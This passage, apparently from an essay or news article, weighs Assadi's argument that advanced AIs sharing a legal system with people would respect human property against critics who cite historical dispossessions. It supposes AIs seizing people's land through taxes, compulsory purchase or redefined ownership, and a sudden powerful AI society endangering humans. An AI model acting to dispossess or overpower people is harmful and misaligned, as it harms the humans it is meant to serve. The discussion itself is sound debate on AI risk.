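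Assadi thinks animals are a poor comparison, partly because people cannot negotiate with them. Organisations of very different ability respect each other's property when they share a legal system. Amazon, for example, could outmanoeuvre a man selling ice cream on a beach in almost any way, but it does not take his stock. Assadi also doubts that AIs will be able to read one another's minds reliably, and he sees no reason why AIs should side together against people when alliances could include both. Denying AIs any rights might itself set them against people, as slavery set slaves against free people. Some slave revolts ended in indiscriminate killing of free people.

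History gives Assadi's critics a good deal of support, however. The United States drove the Cherokees and other peoples off their land in the 1830s, despite having signed treaties with them. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its promises. But settlers did not conclude that their own farms were at risk, and they kept investing in them. The line between settlers and Native Americans was clear enough to limit the precedent, and a line between AIs and people could be just as clear.

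Seizures of property can also continue even when they make others afraid of being next. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants accused of secretly practising Judaism. According to an account by the historian Pieter Emmer, which Salib and Goldstein quote, foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants because a debtor might end up in prison and never repay them. The whole country's trade suffered. The Inquisition carried on because it kept the money and others bore most of the cost.

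Owners can also lose property legally. Between 1604 and 1914, the English Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts, which turned common land into private farms. Many villagers lost the right to graze animals or gather fuel there, often for little compensation. This did not undermine confidence in property, and larger landowners generally ended up with more secure titles. AIs that wanted people's land could obtain it through taxes, compulsory purchase or new rules about what counts as an owner, without alarming one another much.

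Assadi concedes one case in which taking everything probably benefited the stronger side. When British settlers reached Tasmania around 1800, its people had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. The settlers killed many of them in a short war and moved the survivors to a penal colony. He concludes that people would be in the most danger if a separate and far more powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly. He puts the chance of a runaway acceleration in AI software at 5% to 10%, and otherwise expects AIs to join human companies and legal systems gradually.

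Gradual change would give people more time to build protections, but it would also leave more time for laws to change to their disadvantage. Most legal systems protect some owners who can neither defend themselves nor bargain. A baby can inherit a house, for example, and a court will usually stop a trustee from stealing it. But the adults who made those rules had all been children themselves. AIs would never have been human, so they would need some other reason to protect people who had become equally helpless.
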